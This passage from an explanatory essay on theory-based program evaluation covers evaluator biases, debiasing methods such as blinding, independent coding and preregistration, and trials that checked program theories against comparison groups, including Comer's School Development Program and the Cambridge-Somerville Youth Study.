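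An evaluator makes the same mistake when she visits trainees who learned to weld and found work, and each visit fits her theory that welding gets people jobs. To test the theory, she has to look at people who found work without learning to weld. Checking cases that should fit can be useful, since some may not, but it can't show that the true explanation is broader than hers.

People also judge evidence by whether they like the result. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted it, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which study found a deterrent effect. Both sides found more fault with whichever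 study contradicted them. An evaluator who thinks a program works may likewise accept a favorable interview at face value and question an unfavorable one.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who had read that the British won put it at more than half.

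Once an evaluator using Befani's Bayesian method has found the shipyard's note about the welder, she will probably see it as the sort of thing the program theory predicted. She can guard against this hindsight bias by writing down her probabilities before she opens the files.

The evidence on self-serving attribution is less consistent. In an experiment by Johnson, Feigenbaum and Weiby (1964), student teachers tended to take credit when a weak pupil improved and to blame the pupil when he didn't. In White's view, the World Bank did the same when it assessed loans that required economic reforms, crediting the policies if the economy did well and blaming the government for not carrying them out properly if it did badly. But when Ross, Bierbrauer and Polly (1974) had people teach spelling to a boy, the instructors, especially the professional teachers, took more responsibility for failure than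 for success. So readers can't assume that every program's staff will claim too much, although staff whose next grant depends on the report have more reason to than volunteers in a laboratory.

Almost none of these experiments tested working evaluators. Training may reduce such biases, but it didn't protect METR's experts much, and the judges in the Nigerian competition did no better at the related task of predicting success. *Man vs. Machine in Predicting Successful Entrepreneurs* reports that their scores for the business plans were unrelated to the firms' survival, sales or profits three years later. Judging causes can depend on the same skill, because an evaluator who attributes a firm's growth to its good plan is assuming that she can recognize a good plan.

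### Theories that fit the data they collected

Evaluators use a program theory to decide where to look for evidence. This saves time, but it also means they test the theory with evidence they used the theory to choose. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used a computer simulation of scientists to study the risk of choosing evidence this way in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*.

*How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a simulation by Dubova and colleagues. Each simulated scientist was a small neural network that produced a simpler summary of its observations, which served as its theory, and then chose what to observe next. Some chose observations expected to confirm their theory, some chose ones expected to refute it, and some chose cases on which rival theories disagreed. Others chose observations as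 unlike their earlier data as possible, and others chose at random. Dubova and colleagues scored every theory on both the data its scientist had collected and a representative sample of the whole simulated world.

The scientists who tried to confirm, refute or compare theories ended up with theories that fitted their own data well but the wider world badly, because they had collected a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain. Those who chose their observations at random ended up with theories that fitted the wider world better. The theory-guided scientists could not have detected the problem from their own data, which their theories fitted well.

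Dubova wrote in reply to the post that she and her coauthors had expected the scientists who tried to refute theories to win, but that they found no setting in which a theory-guided strategy beat random choice. This result comes from one kind of model, and the simulated scientists were describing patterns, not working out causes. Jessica also points out that nobody can sample at random without some idea of what to sample from.

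Another commenter recalled a real case from economics, in which researchers disagreed about whether people play games the way a standard theory, Nash equilibrium, predicts. Each side kept finding support for its own view because it picked games that suited it. Eventually somebody proposed testing the theory on randomly selected games.

Evaluators can use this idea with little effort. If the charity suggests ten trainees to interview, the evaluator can draw ten names from the full list instead. She can also ask about parts of the trainees' lives that the program theory leaves out. This will give her a fairer picture of what happened to them, though she still won't have a comparison group.

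### Interviewers who don't know the funder

White and Phillips find that considerable bias can affect both what respondents say about causes and how evaluators gather and present those accounts. They quote a 1979 warning that analysts of qualitative data had few guidelines "to guard against self-delusion". Evaluators have since developed several such guidelines.

Researchers at the University of Bath designed one of the most thorough methods, the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP). Local interviewers ask people what has changed in their lives over the past few years, such as their income, food or health, and why. Neither the interviewers nor the people they talk to know which organization or project the study is about. An analyst who does know the project then goes through the transcripts and marks which changes people attributed to it, which fit its program theory although people didn't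 mention the project, and which people put down to something else.

Blinding should make a mention of the program more informative. When the evaluator asked the shipyard trainee directly whether the course had helped, his yes had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Suppose a stranger instead asks trainees an open question about how they found work, and 40 percent of those the course helped mention it, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The ratio would be 4, and a mention would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50 percent to 80 percent, instead of the 60 percent reached after a direct yes. These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones without knowing whom the course helped.

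The best evidence that blinding matters comes from medicine. In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment the patients had received and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36 percent. These doctors and researchers judged the same outcomes as their blinded colleagues, so the difference came from knowing the treatment.

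These assessors only had to judge how patients were doing, while a QuIP interviewer also has to ask why. Blinding can stop her from steering people toward the program and them from flattering its funder. It is less useful in a village where only one charity works, because everybody will guess who sent her. It also can't correct sincere mistakes, like those made by the developers in METR's study or by the men who praised the Cambridge-Somerville youth program decades after it had failed to help them. The Nigerian business owners would probably have made the same errors with a blinded interviewer.

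### Independent coding and a prompt to think again

After the interviews, someone must decide what each answer means. They might read "The course got me out of the house" as crediting the course or as small talk. In independent coding, two people classify the answers separately and then compare results.

Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two coders each read 100 statements, both mark 80 of them as crediting the course, and they agree on 86. If they had each picked their 80 at random, they would have agreed on about 68 anyway (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this element of chance:

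κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result would look much more impressive if the charity reported the uncorrected figure of 86 percent.

A low kappa means that the categories are vague or that one coder is reading something into the answers, but a high kappa shows only that both coders understood the answers in the same way. If the trainees give the course too much credit, careful coders will record the exaggeration, and if both coders work for the charity, they may share its assumptions. Independent coding therefore protects well against one evaluator's idiosyncrasies but very little against an error that everybody makes.

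Prompting people to consider alternatives has better experimental support. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment with two sets of extra instructions. Asking some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favored the study that agreed with them.

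An evaluator can ask whether she would have treated an interview the same way if it had pointed to the opposite conclusion. If a trainee had said that the course was useless, for example, would she have noted that he was the instructor's cousin? Asking this takes little effort, and it is more specific than the usual advice to keep an open mind.

Asking people to think of many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, returned to the war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked people to list ways it could have ended differently. People asked for ten saw the real outcome as more inevitable than people asked for two, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten and concluded that there weren't many. An evaluator who forces herself to list many rival explanations may likewise become too sure of the program theory. Investigating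 two or three serious rivals properly is probably more useful.

### Analysts who have a comparison group

Analysts still have to use judgment when they have a comparison group. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of soccer matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams disagreed because they adjusted for different factors and used different statistical models, and most of their choices were defensible. An evaluator who matches trainees with similar people outside a program faces the same decisions and can try several options before settling on one.

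A randomized trial leaves the analyst fewer of these choices, but the analyst can still pick the outcome that looks best. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI tools counted lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise when programmers write longer code or split a job into smaller parts. They avoided this problem by having developers define each task before random assignment and measuring how long it took.

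Registering the main outcome in advance is a more general safeguard. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that one American institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, two did. This before-and-after comparison has no comparison group, so other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. But the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the results.

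White makes a similar point about bias in general. Quantitative studies suffer from it too, he says, but quantitative researchers have explicit methods for dealing with it and judge each other's studies by how well they use those methods. He doubts that ten evaluators in a room could agree on what makes a good small-n study.

Fixing the measure in advance and assigning tasks at random constrain the analyst more than the participants. METR did both in its follow-up as well, but one developer didn't finish any of the tasks they had to do without AI.

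## Programs tested both by their theory and by a comparison group

A theory-based evaluator collects participants' opinions, records of what the staff did, and measurements of the steps between the program's activities and its intended outcome. The records and measurements might help her reach the right conclusion even when participants misjudge their own lives. For a few programs, researchers gathered this kind of evidence and also followed a comparison group. A reader can work out what the evaluator would probably have concluded without the comparison group, then check that conclusion against the comparison group's results.

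### One school reform in two places

James Comer, a child psychiatrist at Yale, developed his School Development Program for city schools with mostly minority students. CrimeSolutions' *Comer's School Development Program*, a profile on a US Justice Department website that rates programs, sets out the theory that relationships and the social climate in the school improve first, the school then concentrates more on academic work, and students' behavior and test scores improve as a result. Each school forms one team to write and monitor an improvement plan, another to support students with special needs, and a third to involve parents. The adults decide by consensus so that no one loses a vote.

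Federal legislation cited the program as proven before anyone had run a randomized trial of it. According to Cook, the evidence at that point was testimony, some weak studies by the program's own staff, and one study of schools where a court had ordered the program and, at the same time, cut class sizes by about 40 percent.

In *Comer's School Development Program in Prince George's County, Maryland*, Cook, Habib and colleagues reported a trial in 23 middle schools. The district assigned schools at random because a network of scholars would pay for the program only on that condition, and principals had no say in the assignment. The researchers followed more than 12,000 students. The program schools implemented some, but not most, of the program's central elements better than the control schools did, and their students changed no more than students in the control schools.

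On average, students in the program did no better than they would have done without it, but an evaluator who visited only the program schools would not have known this. She would have noticed that much of the program was missing, which should have lowered her expectations, but she would also have found encouraging signs. In analyses that didn't rely on random assignment, Cook and colleagues found that the theory may well be right in many of its predictions about students' psychological and social development, though not about achievement. Test scores did rise in schools with a more explicit academic focus. She could easily have reported that the theory was sound, that the program was helping where schools took it seriously, and that the other schools needed more support.

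Cook and colleagues first wrote that the incomplete program was "probably" the reason for the null result, but in the published version they wrote only that it "may have been". The weaker wording is safer because random assignment determined which schools got the program but not how well they ran it.

*Comer's School Development Program in Chicago* (Cook, Murphy and Hunt, 2000) compared ten program schools with nine control schools over four years. Principals had to apply for the program and agree in advance to let a coin toss decide their school's group. The researchers paid schools for taking part in the measurements and promised the control schools the program at the end.

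| | Prince George's County | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose to take part | The district, for all its middle schools | Individual principals |
| How much of the program schools adopted | Some central elements, but not most | More than control schools, but not all |
| Test scores, relative to control schools | No extra gain | About three percentile points of extra gain in reading and math |
| Other results, relative to control schools | No extra change | Less acting out and better control of anger, but no benefit to mental health |

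The steps in Chicago also came in roughly the order the theory predicts. Students' ratings of the social climate improved soon after the program began. By the last two years, students and teachers rated the academic climate higher than those in the control schools did, and the gains in test scores appeared in the same years.

An evaluator who saw only the program schools in Chicago would probably have concluded, correctly, that the program was a success, but she couldn't have told how much of any rise in test scores it caused. MDRC, a research organization that evaluates social programs, faced this problem when it studied Project GRAD, another school reform. After Project GRAD began, test scores rose at its elementary schools in Houston and Atlanta, but they rose by similar amounts at comparison schools in the same districts, where everybody was under pressure to do well on the state tests.

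### Why the two results differed

Control schools in Prince George's County might have copied the program, which would have hidden its effect. Cook checked for this every year and found that three of ten control schools had borrowed something from the program. At one, a teacher was married to the principal of a program school. At another, a teacher's father worked for the program at Yale and came to give lectures. None of the three borrowed the program's most central elements, so copying probably doesn't explain the null result.

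Incomplete adoption doesn't clearly distinguish the two places either, since the Chicago schools also left out parts of the program. Academic focus is a more plausible explanation for the different results. The program lets districts decide many of its details, and Cook and colleagues describe the Maryland version as a different variant. Scores rose in the Maryland schools that emphasized academic work, and in Chicago they rose as the academic climate improved. But the Chicago principals had also volunteered, which may have made them more willing to change how they ran their schools. With only two trials, which differed in several ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

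Some of the Chicago effect may also come from the schools that left the study. Cook reports that three program schools dropped out after their principals retired and the replacements abandoned the program. (One control school also left, immediately after the coin toss. CrimeSolutions counts five departures in all.) A control school with a new principal had no program to abandon, so schools in turmoil were more likely to disappear from the program group than from the control group, which would make the program look better than it was. But the three missing schools would have had to fall ten points behind the control schools to cancel an average gain of three percentile points in the ten that remained, so their departure probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

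The four schools from the pilot year are another weakness. CrimeSolutions describes them simply as program schools, and mentions matching and random assignment only for the 20 that joined later. Students in the program schools also started with lower test scores than those in the control schools, so they may have had more room to catch up.

### When the comparison schools changed too

In Detroit, evidence about the causal chain changed the meaning of a comparison. Sommerfeld (1994) reported that a local foundation was giving about $17.5 million over ten years to bring Comer's program to 18 of the city's 166 public elementary schools. The evaluation firm Abt Associates then followed program and comparison schools for almost seven years. According to Datta, in *Avoiding Unwarranted Death by Evaluation*, it found no detectable difference between them on a wide range of outcomes. (She describes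 the comparison schools as randomized, although Cook, writing in 2002, knew of no randomized experiments on programs of this type except his own two.)

Abt had also recorded what the comparison schools were doing. By the fifth year, these schools were using Comer's practices about as much as the program schools were, because many of the same ideas were circulating among Detroit schools. In both groups, children did better in schools that used the practices heavily. Datta concludes that the principles behind the program seemed to work whatever name a school gave them, and that it would have been unfair to condemn the program on the null result alone.

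The null result shows that having the program made no detectable difference in a city where other schools were already trying similar things, which is useful for a foundation to know before it spends another $17.5 million. It doesn't settle the different question Datta has in mind, or show that the practices are useless. Cook thinks such overlap between program and control schools is common, because the designers of new programs are often only slightly ahead of their profession and the control schools catch up during the study.

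Datta's evidence for the practices themselves is weaker. A good principal may adopt them fully and also get good results for other reasons, just as motivated welding trainees both learned to weld and found jobs. She also reports that children did better in heavy-use program schools than in heavy-use comparison schools. If the two groups had the same mix of heavy and light users and the same average results, children in light-use program schools must, oddly, have done worse than those in light-use comparison schools. The evaluation may have been too small to detect an overall benefit, or the program may have distracted schools that adopted it halfheartedly.

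A lottery can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose 60 percent of program schools use the practices heavily, compared with 20 percent of control schools, and that average scores are 2 points higher in the program schools. If winning the lottery affects scores only by making a school use the practices, the extra 40 percent of schools must account for the whole difference:

effect of the practices = difference in scores ÷ difference in use = 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points

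The estimate applies to schools that use the practices only because they won the lottery. Statisticians call this technique instrumental variables, and Cook says that randomized experiments are among the few settings where it deals credibly with selection bias. But it would fail in Detroit even if the comparison schools had been chosen by lot. If use of the practices were 60 percent in one group and 58 percent in the other, a chance difference of half a point in average scores would lead to an estimate that the practices raise scores by 25 points.

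Of these cases, Detroit gives the strongest support for theory-based evaluation, because a researcher who had only test scores would have misread the result. But the evidence that corrected the mistake came from inside the comparison schools, so an evaluator who traced the causal chain only in the program schools would have missed it.

Datta gives another example, from a randomized study of new treatments for homeless men. Many of the men in the control and comparison groups knew which treatment they wanted and how to get it. The study found no evidence that the new treatments were better, largely because the groups no longer differed.

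### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, began planning an experiment to keep boys in two poor Massachusetts cities out of trouble. He believed that a steady adult friend could build a boy's character and strengthen his family, and he called this "directed friendship". Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) report in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* that psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 traits and sorted them into pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor, with a few exceptions, mainly to keep brothers in the same group.

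The staff delivered most of what Cabot had planned. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (Joan McCord, 1978) reports that counselors visited each family about twice a month for an average of five years. More than half of the boys got tutoring, over 100 got medical or psychiatric help, a quarter went to summer camp, and most came into contact with the Boy Scouts, the YMCA or similar groups. The counselors wrote detailed reports of every meeting. In 1942, the study had to drop some boys and their partners because of wartime shortages, leaving 253 pairs.

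An evaluator with only the counselors' files could have made a strong case that the program worked. Court records checked in 1948 would have strengthened that case, because 70 percent of the treated boys had never appeared in court, even though about half the boys in the study had been considered "difficult" at the start. But 72 percent of the untreated boys had never appeared in court either. The table gives figures from the 2019 study and from *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022).

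| Outcome | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Had appeared in court by 1948 (of 325) | 96 | 92 |
| Convicted of a serious crime by 1956 (of 253) | 107 | 95 |
| Total convictions by 1956 | 315 | 344 |
| Died before age 40 (of 253) | 18 | 14 |
| Known to have died by the end of 2017 (of 253) | 231 | 215 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But in the 1970s McCord traced nearly all the men and found signs of harm. *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the project's web page at Northeastern University, lists these signs. The treated men were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism and mental illness, to have a stress-related illness such as high blood pressure, to find their work unsatisfying and to die before 35. Among men who had committed any crime, the treated men were more likely to have committed another. The treated men did no better than the untreated men on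 any outcome.

About two-thirds of the treated men McCord found said that the program had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son, who helped her trace the men, recalls that some called it "one of the best things that happened in my life". Her research assistant remembers others saying that they would have gone to prison without their counselors. Some of them may have been right, but an evaluator who took these accounts as typical would have recommended the program to other cities. McCord was so surprised by her results that she restarted the analysis.

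### How strong the evidence of harm is

McCord couldn't find 26 of the men for her 1978 analysis, but she kept the men they were paired with. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane argue that she should have removed both members of any incomplete pair, because this prevents uneven losses from biasing the comparison. She did so in 1981, using 241 complete pairs, and again reported harm.

There are other reasons for caution. The result on repeat crimes covers only men with at least one conviction, and the program may have affected which men were convicted. McCord also looked at many outcomes, so some differences are more likely to be due to chance. The coin toss also seems to have slightly favored the untreated group. Welsh and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that the untreated boys started out better off on 19 of 20 measured traits. The differences were small, but 31 percent of the treated boys had absent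 fathers, compared with 23 percent of the others. Such disadvantages tend to occur together, so one modest imbalance could explain most of the 19 differences.

The 2019 study followed the men into their eighties and nineties and found no significant difference in how long the treated and untreated men lived. This weakens the evidence of harm without refuting it. Comparing the share of men who had died in each group is not very informative once about nine in ten have died, because the two shares are bound to converge. The death rate at any given age is a better measure, and the study estimated that it was 18 percent higher for the treated men, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Two criminologists, Farrington and Hawkins, have suggested that the earlier harm may have been rather weak, which seems fair. The evidence that the program didn't prevent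 crime is much clearer than the evidence that it hurt people.

It is even less certain why the program might have hurt people. McCord came to think that the summer camps were to blame, because boys who spent weeks together with little supervision could teach each other to misbehave. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still regards bad influence among the boys as a supported explanation. But counselors decided who went to camp, and they may have sent the most troubled boys. Comparing the campers with their untreated partners can't fully rule this out, because no counselor ever judged whether the partners needed a summer away. Freakonomics Radio reports that boys who stayed in the program longer did worse, but this finding has the same problem, because counselors may have spent more years on the boys who worried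 them most.

### What a trial leaves open

The trial in Cambridge and Somerville tested visits, tutoring, medical care and camps together, so it couldn't show which of them caused the harm. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that trials generally have this limitation. They imagine a laboratory that mails reminder postcards to people called for jury duty. Half of the postcards, chosen at random, warn of fines or prison, and these increase attendance by 10 percent. The researchers conclude that the threats worked, but the threatening postcards also have more text, and people may just have taken a longer message more seriously. When the researchers repeat the trial in a richer county next door, the threatening postcards have no effect.

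Esterling and colleagues write such a conclusion as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the conditions. Random assignment supports the word "causes". The researcher has to justify the other three parts with theory and knowledge of the setting, and a program theory helps with all three. In Chicago, for example, α might be Comer's teams, the emphasis on academic work, or attention from university researchers. The effect, β, might be better learning or just better test scores. The conditions, γ, include principals who wanted the program, which Prince George's County didn't require.

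People also disagree about what a trial found. In 2015 CrimeSolutions reviewed both of Cook's studies of Comer's program and rated the program "no effects". In 2021 it reviewed the Chicago study again with a new scoring system and changed the rating to "promising", although nobody had collected new data. Someone checking a theory-based evaluation of the program against the official rating would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the year.

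### Testing the method itself

None of these studies directly tested how often theory-based evaluators get the right answer. Researchers have directly tested comparison groups, though, by replacing a randomized trial's control group with people chosen by some other method and checking whether the estimated effect changes. Cook reports that it often does. He adds that even where studies without random assignment agree with trials on average, their results vary more from one study to the next.

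In an equivalent test, evaluators would get the records, measurements and interviews from a trial's program group and write down whether the program worked, and how well, before seeing any data from the control group. Neither Cook's teams nor McCord did this. Anyone who now tries to work out what an evaluator in Chicago or Cambridge would have concluded already knows the trials' results, and Fischhoff's students showed how hard it is to ignore such knowledge.

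The test would also need many programs, selected without regard to their results. Cambridge-Somerville is famous largely because its results were so shocking, and a list of famous cases will make evaluators look worse than they are. Even a complete list of trials would be unrepresentative. Cook says random assignment is easiest when a program is short, requires no teacher training and has more applicants than places. Evaluators are most likely to rely on program theory alone for programs unlike these, such as a campaign to change a national law, and no trial can show how often they are right about those.

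## What published theory-based evaluations do in practice

Reviews of published theory-based evaluations suggest that most evaluators write down a program theory, but many don't test it. The method requires them to collect data on each step of the theory and to test it against rival explanations. Reviewers can check whether evaluators do this, but nobody knows how often the evaluators reach the right answer.

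### Theories without the data to test them

In the 1990s Weiss and a graduate student, Johanna Birckmayer, reviewed about thirty studies that included at least some theory. Many of the evaluators had described a theory but collected no data on its central ideas. One program used principles of organizational development to reduce disorder in schools, but the published evaluation didn't cover the organizational side. Another program tried to improve young children's thinking so that they would gain confidence, then motivation, then success, but its evaluators didn't track those steps. Evaluations like these may measure a program's results well, but they can't show whether the theory explains those results.

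Other evaluators did follow the steps in the causal chain. Cohen and Rice studied an attempt to prevent adolescent drug use by involving parents. Few parents could be persuaded to take part, and those who came didn't believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they didn't monitor the friendships. The evaluators could see that both steps had failed without using a comparison group.

Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published papers and found that the evaluators didn't always explain how their data related to the program's theory. The approach still had benefits, such as identifying unnecessary parts of a program in at least one case. Six papers are too few to show how common the problem or the benefits are.

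*A Systematic Review of Theory-Driven Evaluation Practice* (Coryn, Noakes and colleagues, 2011) compared 45 evaluations from 1990 to 2009 with what leading theorists prescribe. *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011) reports that all 45 formulated some kind of theory, but that the review doesn't distinguish theories about how a program works from theories about how staff deliver it. An evaluator of the welding course who had only a theory of delivery would check that the instructor turned up and the trainees attended, but might never ask why learning to weld should lead to a job.

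The same weakness appears in realist evaluation, a branch of the field in which evaluators study what makes a program work, for whom and in what circumstances. In *Methods in realist evaluation*, Renmans and Pleguezuelo (2023) found that these evaluators rely mostly on interviews and often have no theoretical reason for the methods they use or the people they study. The evaluators' findings therefore depend heavily on how well the people they happen to interview can judge causes.

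Daniel Stufflebeam, another evaluation scholar, concluded in 2001 that theory-based evaluation had little to recommend it because it is usually not feasible to do properly. Rogers disagreed and pointed to good examples, including a study that compared four theories of health behavior instead of relying on one. By 2007 she thought evaluators were ignoring their own theories less often than Weiss had found, though many still used them simplistically.

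### Contribution analysis in print

Contribution analysis, Mayne's procedure for building and challenging a "contribution story", requires evaluators to consider other influences on the outcome. Published examples should therefore be better than average at testing rival explanations. For a long time, however, there were hardly any examples, and Dybdal and colleagues noted that few applications had been published despite wide attention to the method.

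They also traced how Mayne's claims for contribution analysis grew. In 1999 and 2001 he accepted that experiments were the best way to establish a cause. By 2011 he argued that other approaches could be valid, and he wanted evaluators to disprove alternative explanations. Yet he also allowed a "minimalist" contribution story, which requires only a theory of change and evidence that the program delivered its expected outputs. The contribution claim then rests largely on "the inherent strength of the postulated theory of change".

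That may be enough for a clinic that gives children a proven vaccine, but not for the welding course, which could deliver every lesson and certificate without raising employment.

Sebastian Lemire, one of Dybdal's co-authors, argued in *Contribution Analysis* (2010) that the method was good at finding outside influences but not at determining how much each one mattered. Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal then proposed the Relevant Explanation Finder in *Making contribution analysis work* (2012). In this framework, evaluators rate each influence or rival explanation on criteria such as how certain it is and how widespread its effects are.

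*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) is the broadest review so far. It covers 20 publications by Mayne himself and 33 articles that explicitly applied or discussed the method, selected from 202 found in ten evaluation journals. Nielsen and Lemire traced how the method had developed, but didn't count how many evaluators had tested rival explanations or claimed more than their evidence supported. They repeat another scholar's suggestion that some work is contribution analysis in name only. They also left out unpublished reports and journals on particular subjects, such as public health, so their review covers only part of what evaluators do.

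*The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions* (Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) provides more counts, but from only seven studies, found by searching 15 databases. Three of the seven were reflections on the evaluators' experience.

| Practice | Studies, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developed the theory of change retrospectively | 6 |
| Included alternative explanations in the theory of change | 1 |
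| Used the Relevant Explanation Finder | 2 |
| Had an independent panel assess the contribution claim | 1 |
| Specified which of Mayne's levels of analysis they used | 1 |
| Described the method as slow and resource-intensive | 7 |

The seven studies in the table rarely set out rival explanations beside the theory. This doesn't mean that six of them ignored rivals, because an evaluator can test them without putting them in her diagram, and the four empirical studies all used interviews that provided some evidence about other explanations.

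According to a World Bank blog post, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found similar problems when it reviewed its past evaluations, which had underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently.

### Diagrams drawn after the results

A theory written after the results are in may fit them only because it was written to fit. Suppose the charity's staff and an evaluator draw up the welding course's theory of change after the course has ended. The staff already know that the trainees became more confident and applied for more jobs, so they draw a line from the course to confidence, then to applications, then to jobs. If the trainees had instead become more punctual and made useful contacts, the staff would have drawn those steps. The diagram leaves out steps that didn't happen, so every step in it matches the data when the evaluator checks.

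An example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the course has no effect and the charity has records on six outcomes: confidence, punctuality, contacts, applications, interview skills and health. Each has a 50 percent chance of improving anyway, independently of the others. If the staff name two in advance, both will improve 25 percent of the time. If they wait for the results and draw the diagram with any two that improved, they can complete it whenever at least two of the six improve, which happens 89 percent of the time (57 out of 64).

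Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that both steps the theory names will improve if it is true. If the staff name the steps in advance and both improve, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 25, or 3.6, and an evaluator who was 50 percent confident in the theory should become 78 percent confident. If the staff pick the steps afterwards, the ratio is at most 100 ÷ 89, or about 1.1, and her confidence should rise to at most 53 percent, even though the diagram and data could be identical in both cases.

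Writing a theory retrospectively isn't always this bad. An evaluation from Burkina Faso, *Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care*, began with the observation that more women in one district were using health services after giving birth. The rise had followed the start of a project there. The evaluators then developed the program theory and tested its assumptions, using the Relevant Explanation Finder to look at other explanations. They already knew about the rise, so it can't count as a successful prediction. But the steps between the project and the rise could still have failed the test. For example, women might have said that no community health worker had spoken to them about the services.

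Evaluators who join a program late can often find a theory written earlier. Rogers noted that many funders already required a program theory or logic model in every proposal. That document is dated and was written before anyone knew how the program would turn out. An evaluator who tests the proposal's theory, and reports separately on any theory she develops later, mostly avoids the problem of fitting a theory to known results.

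### Rivals that can't win

An evaluator can also make her theory look good by testing it against a weak alternative. For the welding course, the weakest alternative is that neither the course nor anything else helped the trainees find work. None of them had jobs at the start, so if this were true, almost none would have jobs at the end. Once 50 of them find work, the evaluator can report that she considered an alternative and rejected it.

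Suppose an evaluator is 50 percent confident that the course works. She puts the chance of seeing 50 or more jobs at 60 percent if it works, and at 3 percent if it doesn't and nothing else happened. The likelihood ratio is 20, so seeing 50 or more jobs raises her confidence to 95 percent. But a supermarket may also have opened in April and hired many young people, in which case the chance of 50 or more jobs is 50 percent even if the course was useless. If she thinks the two rival explanations are equally likely, she should put the chance of 50 or more jobs if the course doesn't work at about 27 percent, the average of 3 and 50. Her confidence should then rise only to 69 percent. The first figure was too high because she ruled out one weak rival explanation and treated that as ruling out all of them.

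To make the supermarket a serious rival explanation, she has to spell out what she would expect to see if it were true, in as much detail as the charity's own theory. She can't test "Other factors may have played a role" because it doesn't imply anything specific. A stronger version might read: "A supermarket opened in April and hired anybody who could work shifts, and most of the trainees' jobs came from that."

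| What the evaluator checks | If welding skill got them jobs | If the supermarket did |
|---|---|---|
| Who hired them | Shipyards, garages and building firms | The supermarket, or shops that lost staff to it |
| When they were hired | Throughout the six months | Mostly around April |
| What the employer asked about | A certificate or a test weld | Whether they could work shifts |
| Trainees who failed the welding test | Seldom hired | Hired about as often as the others |

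The results in any row could now contradict the charity's theory. If they match its predictions in every row, the evaluator has good grounds to reject the supermarket as the explanation, though not all other rivals. For example, the last row can't separate the effect of skill from that of motivation. To separate them, she needs to test another rival explanation with its own predictions.

*Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023), a set of standards for judging evidence, uses "uniqueness" for evidence that, like a smoking gun, points to the program rather than a rival explanation.

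Even a careful evaluator may be unsure what counts as a rival explanation. One of the teams that Buetti and colleagues reviewed had trouble telling "influencing factors", which affect how well a program works, from "alternative explanations", which account for the result without it. A busy shipyard could be either, because it may have given the new welders somewhere to work or been so short of people that it would have hired them without training. The evaluator should write down both versions and ask the shipyard how many untrained people it hired.

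### Committing to a test in advance

The simplest way to keep evaluators from adjusting a theory to fit their data is to make a dated record of it before collecting the data. *Evaluating the Impacts of Community-Campus Engagement on Population Health*, a protocol published in 2025, did this for a contribution analysis in two Canadian cities. It shows that this can be done, but not that it improves the conclusions. The best evidence that it does comes from the large heart-disease trials described earlier, which reported far fewer benefits once researchers had to register their main outcome. However, those trials also had comparison groups, which registering a theory does not provide.

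Putting a date on a theory is of little use if no result would count against it, so the evaluator should also write down what would refute each link. For the welding course, she might say that the first link fails if fewer than 40 of the 100 trainees can weld a joint that holds, and that the next fails if most of the employers who hired trainees didn't know or care that they could weld.

Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, two French evaluators, proposed a table that lists every piece of evidence for each link in the theory, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. In the sample that Nielsen and Lemire print, the two confirming entries are rated strong and medium, and the refuting one is rated weak. This is only a template, but an evaluator who rates evidence after seeing which side it favors may well produce the same pattern, because people find more fault with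 evidence they dislike. She could rate the sources before seeing which side they favor, since a payroll record is better evidence than an acquaintance's opinion whether it confirms or refutes the link.

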